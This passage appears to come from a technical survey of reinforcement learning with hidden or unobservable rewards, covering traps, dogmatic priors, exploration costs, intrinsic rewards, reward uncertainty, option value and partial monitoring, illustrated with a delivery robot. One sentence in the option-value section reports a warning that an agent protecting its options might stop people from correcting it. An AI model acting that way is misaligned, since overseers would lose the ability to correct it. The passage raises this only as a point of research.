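Leike and colleagues prove that a form of Thompson sampling meets this standard on average. The agent draws an environment from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for that environment over one effective horizon, a period long enough to cover most of the discounted future, before drawing again. The environments can be partially observable and depend on the whole history, but the true environment must belong to a countable class and the agent must observe its rewards. Because the guarantee holds only on average, the agent may keep making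 bad mistakes forever, as long as their probability goes to zero.

That result holds even if the agent cannot recover from mistakes, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid traps. After the bridge has collapsed, every action is worth zero, so anything the wrecked robot does is optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because any of them might contain "hidden treasure".

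Thompson sampling also has sublinear regret if the environment is *recoverable* and the discounting meets some mild conditions. An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible until time $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy can still obtain almost as much value from then on as an agent that behaved optimally throughout, with the difference going to zero as $t$ grows.

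With a fixed discount factor, recoverability is a strong requirement. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the objective always depends mainly on the next few hundred steps, so a 50-step detour is as harmful late in the agent's life as early on. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest discounting with weights such as $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. The effective horizon then grows, so a detour of fixed length matters less and less.

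### Priors that deter exploration

An agent that believes in a trap may never find out that the trap does not exist. Suppose the robot has been using route B and assigns probability $p$ to a rule that its owner will withdraw it from service if it ever leaves B, after which it would earn nothing. It believes that without this rule, A would be worth 0.8 per round. Switching to A is then worth $0.8(1-p)$ per round and staying on B is worth 0.6, so the robot stays if $p$ is above 0.25. Runs on B have the same results whether or not the rule exists, so $p$ never changes. One run on A would show whether the rule exists, but the robot doesn't try it because it expects to earn less by switching.

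Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this can happen to a very general agent. They study AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that gives positive probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected discounted reward. For any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow $\pi$.

The construction adds one environment to an ordinary prior. It behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but the first deviation sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. The added environment and the ordinary mixture have prior weights in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. Both predict the same experience under $\pi$, so the posterior probability of the added environment stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With values scaled between 0 and 1, a deviation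 is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to be worth more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI deviates only when it expects $\pi$ to be worth less than about 1% of the maximum.

The true environment always has positive probability in AIXI's model class, and AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. It generally does not learn the value of the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter mention two remedies from earlier work, an added exploration component and optimism about untried actions. Either could get the robot off route B. But a robot that tries actions it predicts are dangerous will also try them when the prediction is correct, which puts it back on the bridge. Without some outside information about which dangers are real, the designer has to choose between risking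 a robot that avoids safe actions and risking one that takes dangerous ones.

### When another experiment is not worth its cost

Even with a sensible prior and no traps, an agent may stop experimenting because the information is worth less than the reward it would give up to get it. For example, the microphone on route A registers alarm calls on 51% of runs if the birds are disturbed and 50% if they aren't. Suppose the robot knows the success rates of both routes, uses a discount factor of 0.99, and plans optimally, taking into account what it may learn.

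If the robot gives disturbance a probability above 0.4, a run on A is worth less than a run on B, but the robot may still drive A for the recordings. Each recording reveals very little, though, and discounting gives little weight to the distant future in which the knowledge would be useful. If we treat the belief as changing continuously, a standard calculation shows that the robot stops driving A when its probability of disturbance reaches about 0.434. Route B has no microphone, so the belief never changes after that.

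Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.30 that the birds are disturbed, and in fact they are not. It begins on A, and its belief rises and falls with the recordings. Its expected odds of disturbance stay constant over time, so the chance that the odds ever rise from 0.43 (a probability of 0.30) to 0.77 (a probability of 0.434) is $0.43/0.77$, or about 56%. More often than not, the robot abandons A, the better route, for good and loses 0.2 per round from then on. This happens even though its model is correct, $\theta$ is identifiable, and its plan is the best available given what it knew at the start.

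Leike and colleagues give a more extreme example, which we can illustrate with 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.999. One of the other 100 always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent does not know which one pays. With a discount factor of 0.99, finding the best machine would add at most 0.1 to the agent's discounted return, while each wrong guess costs 0.999. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore stays with the first machine forever. Thompson sampling tries about half of the others before it finds the best one, and then needs about 50,000 rounds to earn back what it lost.

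In both examples the agent settles on a single action and so stops generating the data it needs to learn. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that a continuous choice does not guarantee learning either, even though every change in belief then changes the action a little, and results from two different actions are enough to tell the possibilities apart.

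One of their examples is a firm that chooses the size $x$ of an advertising campaign in each period. It observes sales of

$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \text{noise}$$

and earns $y - x^2/2$. The noise is normally distributed with variance 1. A firm that knew the slope $\beta$ would choose $x = \beta$. Suppose that both true coefficients are 10 but the firm believes that the slope is 5 and the intercept is 35. It chooses $x = 5$.

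| Campaign x | Average sales the firm predicts | Actual average sales | Profit the firm predicts | Actual average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 6 | 65 | 70 | 47 | 52 |
| 10 | 85 | 110 | 35 | 60 |

At $x = 5$ the firm predicts average sales of 60 and gets 60, so it has no evidence that its belief is wrong. But it earns 47.5 per period when it could earn 60. Many other beliefs would also go uncorrected. If the firm believes the slope is $b$ and the intercept is $\alpha + \beta b - b^2$, it chooses $x = b$, and average sales exactly match its prediction.

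A campaign of size 6 would start to expose the error, and a rough calculation shows why the firm may not try one. Let $V$ be the precision of its belief about the slope, which is 1 divided by the variance. By the firm's own reckoning, its uncertainty costs it $1/(2V)$ per period. A campaign that differs by $d$ from its usual one costs $d^2/2$ in expected profit and adds about $d^2$ to $V$, which lowers the cost of uncertainty by about $d^2/(2V^2)$ in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.99, those later periods have a combined weight of 99. The experiment is therefore worthwhile only if

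$$\frac{99\,d^2}{2V^2} > \frac{d^2}{2}, \quad \text{that is, if } V < \sqrt{99} \approx 10 .$$

The size of the experiment doesn't affect whether it is worthwhile, because a smaller experiment costs less but is less informative in the same proportion. Once the standard deviation of the firm's belief about the slope is below about 0.3, no experiment of this kind looks worthwhile.

The firm's campaigns still vary a little as its beliefs change. The companion paper by the same three economists, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), explains why this variation shrinks too quickly for the firm to learn the slope. The firm learns the slope only if the squared differences between its campaigns and their average add up to infinity. When a campaign is close to the average of past ones, its result hardly changes the estimated slope, so the next campaign is close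 to the average too. The differences shrink fast enough for the sum of squares to stay finite. (If they shrank like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the squares would add up to less than 1.65.) Kaji and colleagues prove this for firms that follow a smooth rule, including firms that ignore the future. Part II shows that an optimal, forward-looking policy stays close enough to a smooth rule for the same conclusion to hold.

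Part II contains two main results for every discount factor below 1. If the firm starts with a sufficiently confident belief near one of the misleading ones, its belief stays nearby with probability arbitrarily close to 1. For any Gaussian prior that leaves both coefficients uncertain, the advertising firm ends up with a wrong slope with probability 1. The firm can work this out in advance, but a policy that learned the true slope would be suboptimal by the firm's own standard.

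The second result allows the error in the slope to be arbitrarily small. By the rough calculation above, a firm with a reasonable prior would keep experimenting until its expected loss was about 0.05 per period. A firm loses 12.5 per period only if it starts out both confident and badly mistaken. The simulations of Kaji and colleagues include milder cases. Both true coefficients are 1, the discount factor is 0.6, and the best possible profit is 1.5. Firms that start out expecting a slope of 0.5 have a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 periods, and firms that start out expecting 1.5 have a median of 1.36. These errors cost the firms about 0.11 and 0.06 per period.

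The theorems cover a linear relationship with normally distributed noise, an action chosen from an interval, and a payoff that varies smoothly with the action. They exclude some special parameter values, which in the advertising example are only the true slopes that lie exactly at an end of the permitted range of campaigns. All the firm's data come from its own campaigns, and Kaji and colleagues note that outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could change the conclusion.

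The exception is an infinitely patient firm, which cares only about its long-run average profit. A temporary loss does not affect that average, so any policy that learns the true coefficients and then settles on the best campaign achieves the highest possible average. This is consistent with the rough calculation, in which the weight on later periods and the precision at which the firm stops experimenting both grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. The difference between average and discounted profit also explains why Thompson sampling can have good regret bounds and still not be optimal for a discounting agent. Regret bounds of the kind that Goo and Hong prove count a loss today the same as a loss in the distant future, while a discounting agent gives full weight to the immediate losses from experimenting and less weight to the later benefits.

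### The alarm that may never ring

A designer who wants an agent to explore more than its objective justifies can add a bonus for exploring. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that some common bonuses reward the wrong thing. In their example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses between two permanent modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Play mode keeps the display on, and after startup the button the agent presses determines the digit shown, while the colour is random. The agent already knows this rule, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

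The delay is identifiable, because any two possibilities eventually lead to different experiences. But an agent that skips the inspection can never be sure that the alarm won't ring, because however long it has waited, the alarm could be set for the next moment. If the agent must say by a deadline whether the alarm will ever ring, any method it uses will be wrong at least half the time in at least one case.

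A Bayesian agent might instead assign probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first tick, 1/8 to the second, and so on. After ten silent ticks, its probability that the alarm will still ring is 1 in 1,025. Its average uncertainty goes to zero, but the worst case doesn't improve. Harm that appears only after an unknown delay raises the same difficulty, and a long quiet period is reassuring only to the extent that the prior makes long delays unlikely.

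Viteri and colleagues then work out which mode an agent would choose if it maximised each bonus exactly, which rules out poor training as the cause. One bonus is larger for observations the agent has seen less often. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection, because the display offers more variety. Bonuses for surprising observations have the same effect, because the agent can never predict the random colours. A bonus for influence over future observations does too, because the buttons change the digit on the display.

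An information-gain bonus rewards the agent for changes in its beliefs about the unknown delay. It leads the agent to inspect over any finite period and with any discount factor below 1. But over an infinite period without discounting, the total bonus is exactly two bits with or without the inspection, so it no longer favours inspecting. Viteri and colleagues prove that this problem disappears when there are finitely many possible worlds and each has positive prior probability. No bonus of this kind would help a delivery robot without a microphone, because when the success rates are known, no route gives it any information about $\theta$.

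In another example, the world contains two unknown bits. The agent's first action reveals one of them, and all later observations are blank. Each bit is identifiable because some policy reveals it, but no policy reveals both. Identifiability requires only that, for any two values of the parameter, some policy would lead to different experiences. To learn the parameter, the agent needs a single policy that separates the true value from every alternative, and it has to follow that policy for long enough. No such policy exists if the parameter is unidentifiable. Even if the parameter is identifiable, there may be no such policy, or the agent may have good reason not to follow it.

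## How does learning an expected reward differ from learning the reward function?

An agent that can't learn its reward function can often still calculate an average of it and maximise that average perfectly. The average may be over chance, because the same action doesn't always bring the same reward, or over the agent's uncertainty about which reward function is true. Both averages leave out information that sometimes matters.

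### Averaging over chance

Suppose route A does disturb the birds, and the penalty is either 0.5 on every run or 5 with a one-in-ten chance on each run. The average penalty is 0.5 per run either way. The expected discounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum of expected rewards, so every policy has the same value in both cases. An agent that maximises expected return needs only the mean reward of each action in each state. It can be wrong about the rest of the reward distribution and still act optimally.

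An observer also cannot learn anything about the rewards beyond their means from such an agent's behaviour. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. The expert chooses each action with a probability that depends on its expected return, so the learner could not distinguish a steady penalty from a rare, large one with the same mean, however many demonstrations it saw.

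Mean rewards aren't enough when the objective isn't a plain sum. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, consider agents with several objectives. The reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and a utility function turns the totals into a single score. In their example, the score is the smaller of two objectives' totals, so the agent can't do well by neglecting either objective.

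The agent can play safe, which always gives a total of (3, 3) and a score of 3. Or it can gamble, which gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and then choose a further reward of either (4, 0) or (0, 4). An agent that sees the result of the gamble picks the opposite reward and always scores 4. An agent that can't see the result picks wrongly half the time, ending with (8, 0) or (0, 8) and a score of 0. It averages 2, which is worse than playing safe.

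A model of mean rewards can't replace the missing observation. It predicts (2, 2) for the gamble in every episode, although that result never occurs, so it doesn't help the agent choose the next action. An agent with this kind of objective therefore needs its actual rewards even after it has stopped learning, whereas a finished policy for a plain sum of a single reward does not. This matters when designers use thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors or accelerometers to measure a robot's rewards during training, then deploy the robot without this equipment.

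Vamplew and Foale suggest that designers who expect this should train the agent on the modelled rewards from the start. This works in the example, where the gamble followed by either further reward gives a modelled total of (6, 2) or (2, 6). Both score 2, so the agent learns to play safe. But if the episode ended straight after the gamble, the modelled total would be (2, 2), which scores 2, while the real score would always be 0. An agent trained on modelled scores would prefer this worthless gamble to a certain (1, 1). A safer method is to show the agent only the modelled rewards during training but score its episodes with the real ones.

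This difficulty disappears if the designers care only about the balance between objectives over many episodes and therefore apply the utility function to the average totals. The agent can then gamble and choose the further reward by tossing a coin. Its average total is (4, 4), which has a utility of 4, higher than that of playing safe. The agent can do this without ever seeing a reward.

### Averaging over uncertainty about the reward function

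Suppose the delivery robot has learned both success rates and assigns probability $q$ to disturbance. It then expects a run on A to be worth $0.8 - 0.5q$ and a run on B to be worth 0.6, so it should use A if $q$ is below 0.4 and B if $q$ is above 0.4.

The same reasoning works in any environment, as long as the agent will learn nothing more about its reward function. Let $w(r)$ be its probability for reward function $r$, and define the posterior-mean reward as

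$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_r w(r)\, r(s,a).$$

Because experience carries no information about $r$, a given policy produces the same distribution of states and actions under every candidate reward function. We can therefore exchange the average over reward functions with the average over histories:

$$\sum_r w(r)\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\bar r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

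The left side is the return the agent expects from policy $\pi$, given its uncertainty. The right side is the value of $\pi$ in a problem where the reward function is known to be $\bar r$. So the agent should solve that simpler problem. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) reach the same conclusion in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In their model, a person eventually tells the agent its true reward. As the expected wait for this information grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise $\bar r$.

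With $q = 0.3$, a run on A has a posterior-mean reward of 0.65, although its true reward is either 0.8 or 0.3. The robot can still maximise the posterior mean exactly without finding out which value is right, but it loses the benefit of knowing, as the table shows.

| Probability of disturbance q | Best route | Expected reward per run | Expected reward if the robot knew θ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
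| 0 | A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.2 | A | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | A | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | A or B | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 1 | B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

A robot that knew $\theta$ could choose the better route in each case, but the actual robot has to choose one route for both, so it chooses the one with the higher average reward. The difference between the two robots' average rewards is the actual robot's Bayesian regret per run, and no policy can make it smaller.

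A policy can increase the Bayesian regret, though. With $q = 0.3$, posterior sampling would use B in 30% of rounds, which would raise the regret from 0.09 to 0.105 per run.

### Perceived effective reward

If the agent is still learning, it can update the average as it goes. Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defines the *perceived effective reward* as the true reward the agent expects to have received, given everything in its history:

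$$\tilde r(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\big(r_t \mid h_t\big).$$

The agent can always compute this number, at least in principle, because it depends only on the history and the prior. Averaging $\tilde r(h_t)$ over histories gives the average of $r_t$, so every policy has the same expected return under $\tilde r$ as under the true reward. Replacing the true reward with $\tilde r$ might therefore seem to turn a problem with hidden rewards into an ordinary one.

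An agent can compute its expected reward and still be unable to learn which action is best, as Kosoy's example of two hypotheses shows. At each step the agent goes left or right and enters one of two hidden states, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with a true reward of 0. Under the first hypothesis, left always leads to the state with reward 1 and right to the state with reward 0. Under the second, the directions are swapped. The agent should therefore always go left under the first hypothesis and always right under the second. But it receives the same observation at every step, whatever happens, so it cannot learn from any experiment which hypothesis is true.

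(The rewards of the two states are known in this example, and the agent is uncertain about where its actions lead. Naming each state after the action that leads to it turns this into uncertainty about the reward function, with the same observations and the same best actions.)

Suppose the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely. Its perceived effective reward is then 1/2 at every step under every policy. This correctly gives its expected return, but the regret depends on which reward we use:

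| | Agent's average reward | Reward of an agent that knows the true hypothesis | Bayesian regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Perceived effective reward | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The essay explains that after the replacement, the agent used for comparison knows everything observable about the environment but must still calculate its reward as if it didn't know which hypothesis was true. The regret falls to zero because the comparison has become easier, while the agent being evaluated earns exactly what it did before.

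For this reason, a claim that an agent converges to the optimum has to specify the reward. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't yet know the success rates and gives disturbance a fixed probability of 0.3. It could give itself a reward of 1 for each successful delivery, minus 0.15 for each run on A. If an ordinary learning algorithm with sublinear regret uses this as its reward signal, the robot ends up using A on nearly every run. Its designers could correctly report that its average loss in perceived effective reward goes to zero. But this guarantee doesn't limit the loss in true reward. If the route disturbs the birds, the robot loses 0.3 in true reward on every run on A, for as long as it operates.

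According to the essay, applying a general-purpose algorithm to the perceived effective reward might also take far more computation, because this reward may be a much more complicated function than the one it replaces.

### Utilities defined on histories

The perceived effective reward is an objective that depends only on what the agent has done and observed. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops a general theory of such objectives. It replaces the sum of rewards in AIXI, the idealised Bayesian agent, with a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each possible history, and shows that an optimal policy exists whenever $u$ is continuous.

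Such an agent knows the utility of every history and can be uncertain only about which history will occur. A utility function over histories can't represent a hidden reward component, because two parameter values can produce the same history but different true rewards. To give the delivery robot such a function, its designers must assign a number to each outcome of a run along A, such as 0.85 for a success and −0.15 for a failure when $q = 0.3$. The robot is then certain of its objective, though its designers are still uncertain about the birds.

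Kosoy points out that for any policy and any prior, we can construct a reward that depends on the whole history and makes the policy optimal. For example, the reward can be 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes. So knowing that an agent is optimal for some utility function on histories tells us almost nothing about its behaviour.

Even this framework leaves open how to value the steps after a history ends. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite history, which one can interpret as a chance that the agent dies. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent chooses at each step between a safe reward of 1 and a reward of 2 with a 50% chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe reward is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the steps after the end count as zero. If each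 of those steps counts as $c$ instead, always taking the risk is worth $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 c$, which is more than 1 when $c$ exceeds 1/2. The agent can't learn $c$ from experience, because it has no experience after the end.

An agent that cannot observe its reward can still act on an estimate of it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a bodyguard robot that can protect someone from assassins only by blocking bullets with its body. The robot will never observe whether the person survived. But if it assigns a probability to their survival, it can calculate the expected reward of stepping in and compare it with the alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose, but the robot's estimate is not guaranteed to improve.

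### When the true reward may be revealed later

The proof that an agent should maximise $\bar r$ assumed that it would learn nothing more about its reward. Suppose instead that a warden is surveying the nests and will tell the robot the result after $n$ runs. The robot will then use A if the birds are undisturbed and B otherwise. Its later behaviour depends on the true reward function, so we can no longer swap the order of the two averages in the proof.

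This matters if the robot can lose options in the meantime. Suppose its owner makes a one-time offer to move the depot to the start of route A. That would raise A's success rate from 0.8 to 0.85 but put B out of reach for good. With $q = 0.3$, the move raises the posterior-mean reward from 0.65 to 0.70 per run, so a robot that maximised this average would accept. If it declines, it earns 0.65 per run until the survey arrives and 0.74 on average afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, declining is better if

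$$0.65\,(1 - 0.99^n) + 0.74 \times 0.99^n > 0.70,$$

which holds if the survey arrives within 58 runs.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, an agent knows how its environment works but not its reward function, and a person reveals that function at some time $t$, which may be random. From then on the agent acts optimally for the true reward. Its value, scaled to a per-step amount, splits into two parts:

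$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{i}\,\bar r(s_i)\Big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big(\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}(s_t)\Big).$$

The sum counts the mean reward the agent collects while it waits. $\mathrm{POWER}(s)$ measures how well placed the agent is in state $s$ to pursue whatever reward function it may receive. It is calculated by finding the value of the best policy from $s$ for each possible reward function, leaving out the current step's reward, averaging over the reward functions, and scaling the result to a per-step amount. In the depot example, $\mathrm{POWER}$ is 0.74 if the robot declines the offer and 0.70 if it accepts.

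Only the mean reward matters if $\mathrm{POWER}$ is the same in every state, as it is for the original robot, which can always use either route. If the mean reward is the same in every state, only later flexibility matters. A taxi driver without a passenger is in roughly that position and waits wherever many different trips would be easy to start.

The calculation becomes simpler if the person has the same chance $p$ of revealing the reward at every step. The agent can then treat the waiting period as an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

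$$(1-p)\,\bar r(s) + p\;\mathbb{E}_r\big(V^*_r(s)\big)$$

and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$, where $V^*_r(s)$ is the best value attainable from $s$ under reward function $r$. For the depot offer, this reward is $0.65(1-p) + 74p$ if the robot declines and $0.70(1-p) + 70p$ if it accepts. Declining is better if $p$ is above about 1.2%, or roughly one chance in 80 per run.

The survey helps because the robot can change its route afterwards. Before the survey arrives, the robot can't expect it to make A look better, because a run on A is worth 0.8 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3, which averages to the 0.65 the robot already assigns. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) require the same consistency from an agent that is still working out its values. They call this a reflection principle and use it to extend the statistician I. J. Good's 1967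 theorem that free information can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. They prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values before acting raises expected utility.

In their model, the agent refines an option by distinguishing different ways of carrying it out. "Use route A", worth 0.65, might be split into using it by day, worth 0.5, and using it at night, worth 0.8. If day and night runs are equally common, the average is still 0.65, but the robot can now choose to use the route at night. The two new values have to come from somebody's judgement about the birds, since no delivery record could have supplied them, so this kind of refinement adds a source of information about the reward.

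One condition of Good's theorem is that the agent's choices don't change the probabilities of the facts it is uncertain about. Turner and colleagues similarly assume that the agent's actions don't affect when the revelation happens. They warn that keeping options open can be harmful outside the model. An agent that shares its environment with people might protect its ability to pursue its present objective by preventing them from correcting it.

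### Knowing the reward and acting well

When an agent can choose what to ask about its reward, the best question depends on how the answer will be used. Bajgar and colleagues distinguish two goals. A scientist who studies the motives of mice in a maze wants to know the reward function itself, and should choose the demonstrations that most reduce uncertainty about it. Someone training an apprentice, such as a driving system that learns from a human driver, wants a policy that performs well. The apprentice doesn't need to know how much worse one action is than another once it knows which is worse.

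Suppose the delivery robot can order one survey, and there is a third route besides A and B. This route has a success rate of 0.3 and a hidden penalty that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. Surveying it would resolve 1 bit of uncertainty about the reward function, while surveying A would resolve only 0.88 bits, because the robot already thinks the birds are probably undisturbed. A robot trying to learn as much as possible about its reward function would therefore survey the third route, which it will never use, even though surveying A would raise its expected reward from 0.65 to 0.74 per run.

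Bajgar and colleagues turn each goal into a rule for choosing the state from which the expert should start the next demonstration. Reward-EIG picks the state that should reveal most about the reward. PAC-EIG picks the state that should reveal most about whether the apprentice's current policy makes serious mistakes, and Bajgar and colleagues bound the expected number of demonstrations it needs. They also show how an earlier method, which requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, can fail. One of their test environments has a "jail" that the agent can enter but not leave. Every action there is equally useless, so the expert acts at random and remains unpredictable. The learner can therefore keep requesting demonstrations from the jail without learning anything.

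Acting well can mean getting the highest expected reward, or it can mean getting a return close to the best possible with high probability. PAC-EIG requires the second ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). With $q = 0.3$, the delivery robot has the highest expected reward if it always uses A, but it then has a 30% chance of losing 0.3 on every run. If it always uses B, it loses at most 0.2. An owner who wants to be 95% sure of losing no more than 0.25 per run should therefore choose B.

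### An average fixed in advance

Designers often settle an agent's reward function before the agent has learned how its environment works. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse this case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer has a true reward function $r^*$ over outcomes and gives the agent some information about it, which the agent uses to construct a proxy $\hat r$. The agent then learns the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

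Any proxy can be replaced with the conditional expectation of the true reward,

$$\hat r' = \mathbb{E}\big(r^* \mid \hat r\big).$$

Marklund and colleagues call a proxy with this property *coherent*. They prove that the replacement never lowers the expected true reward, provided that $r^*$ is independent of which distributions over outcomes the agent can bring about. But because $\hat r'$ is calculated from $\hat r$, it contains no new information about $r^*$. It is therefore subject to the same lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain:

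$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\big(v \,\|\, \varepsilon\big).$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, in bits. Performance below $v$ counts as catastrophic, and $v$ is no higher than what the best policy chosen without any information would earn. $\varepsilon$ is roughly what a capable agent would earn if it maximised an arbitrary reward function, and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $\varepsilon$. An agent that knew the environment and aimed for a given outcome would achieve it with some probability, averaged over possible environments; $p$ is the largest such probability across all outcomes. If $v$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

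The bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues extend it to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward. They argue that $p$ would often be about as small for a group as for a single outcome. How far the result applies in practice depends largely on whether they are right about $p$.

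An agent can maximise its best estimate of the true reward and still do worse than a policy chosen without any information. The linearity argument does not rule this out, because it requires an average based on everything the agent knows, while a coherent proxy uses only what the designer conveyed. In the model, uninformed policies tend to produce acceptable outcomes, even though most attainable outcomes are bad. An agent that knew this and could see where uninformed policies lead would have evidence that those outcomes were acceptable. The agent in the theorem learns the environment but does not update its reward estimate. If an agent did update on this evidence, its expected true reward could not be lower than that of an uninformed policy, because it could always choose that policy.

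The delivery robot can lose reward in the same way. The earlier designer believed that birds avoid open meadow, and so would lower the probability of disturbance from 0.45 to 0.2 on learning that A succeeds 80% of the time. If the designer fixes the average penalty at 0.225 before the robot discovers this success rate, the robot values a run on A at 0.575 and uses B. A robot that updates the probability values the same run at 0.7 and uses A. By the designer's beliefs, fixing the average too early loses 0.1 reward per run.

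## When can a hidden reward be inferred from other observations?

An agent without a reward signal can still learn about its reward if something else it observes depends on that reward. The microphone on route A was a simple case, with one sensor and one unknown penalty. Agents usually face several unknowns, and each action reveals something different about them. *Partial monitoring* is the study of when such observations are enough to find the best action, and how much reward an agent must give up to collect them.

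### Estimating a difference in reward

In a partial monitoring problem, the learner chooses an action in each round, earns a reward it doesn't see, and receives an observation that may be related to the reward. There are no states, so every round starts afresh. For example, a seller names a price and learns only whether the customer buys. If the customer would have paid more, the seller loses the difference and never learns its size.

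The learner does know how rewards and observations depend on the parameter $\theta$. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) covers the case in which both depend on it linearly and $\theta$ is a list of unknown numbers. Action $a$ earns $\phi_a \cdot \theta$ on average, and the learner observes $M_a\theta$ plus noise, where the list $\phi_a$ and the matrix $M_a$ contain known weights. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner observes the reward itself, so the two sets of weights are the same.

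To choose between actions $a$ and $b$, the learner needs only the difference between their rewards. It can estimate this difference if the difference is a linear combination of quantities that some actions reveal:

$$\phi_a - \phi_b = \sum_k M_k^{\top} w_k \quad\text{implies}\quad (\phi_a - \phi_b)\cdot\theta = \sum_k w_k \cdot M_k\theta .$$

The learner takes each action $k$ many times, averages what it observes, and adds up the averages using the weights $w_k$.

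The delivery robot gives a two-dimensional example. Suppose it knows that route B is worth 0.6 per run but doesn't know route A's success rate $s$ or hidden cost $c$, which can be any number from 0 to 0.5. The robot has to estimate the value of a run on A, $s - c$, which has weights $(1, -1)$ on $(s, c)$. Deliveries reveal $s$, which has weights $(1, 0)$. No multiple of $(1, 0)$ equals $(1, -1)$, so the test fails. A robot that succeeds on 80% of its runs on A can't tell whether A is worth 0.8, 0.3 or something in between.

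Now suppose a sound meter on route A registers both the doorbell at each successful delivery and the birds' alarm calls, and its average reading is $s + 2c$. The meter reports neither the reward nor the hidden cost, but the test now passes, because

$$(1, -1) = 1.5\,(1, 0) - 0.5\,(1, 2).$$

If the success rate is 0.8 and the average reading is 1.8, the robot estimates that A is worth $1.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.3$, and it uses B.

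As with the microphone, this works only because the robot knows how strongly the meter responds to the birds. Otherwise, a reading of 1.8 could come from a hidden cost of 0.5 and a factor of 2, or a hidden cost of 0.1 and a factor of 10, and the best route would be different in each case.

A learner can sometimes infer the difference between two rewards without being able to infer either one. In one version of the *dueling bandit*, it picks two actions at once, receives both rewards without seeing them, and observes roughly how much better one was than the other. The learner couldn't tell if 10 were added to every reward, but the best action would stay the same.

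### Four rates of regret

Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, classify problems with finitely many actions and outcomes by how fast the best possible algorithm's worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds $T$. There are only four rates. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, complete the classification for problems in which an adversary may choose the outcomes, and correct errors in earlier analyses. Kirschner and colleagues prove that the same four rates, up to logarithmic factors, cover linear problems with finitely many actions.

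| Class | Regret grows like | At T = 1,000,000 | Standard example | Delivery robot that knows its success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One action is best whatever the parameter | Hidden cost of at most 0.1 |
| Easy | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 | Ordinary bandit | Microphone on route A |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | Spam filter that can buy labels at a high price | Noisy surveys of the nests, for a fee |
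| Hopeless | $T$ | 1,000,000 | Spam filter that never sees a label | No information about the birds |

The figures for a million rounds leave out constant factors. Except in the top row, the robot's hidden cost can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

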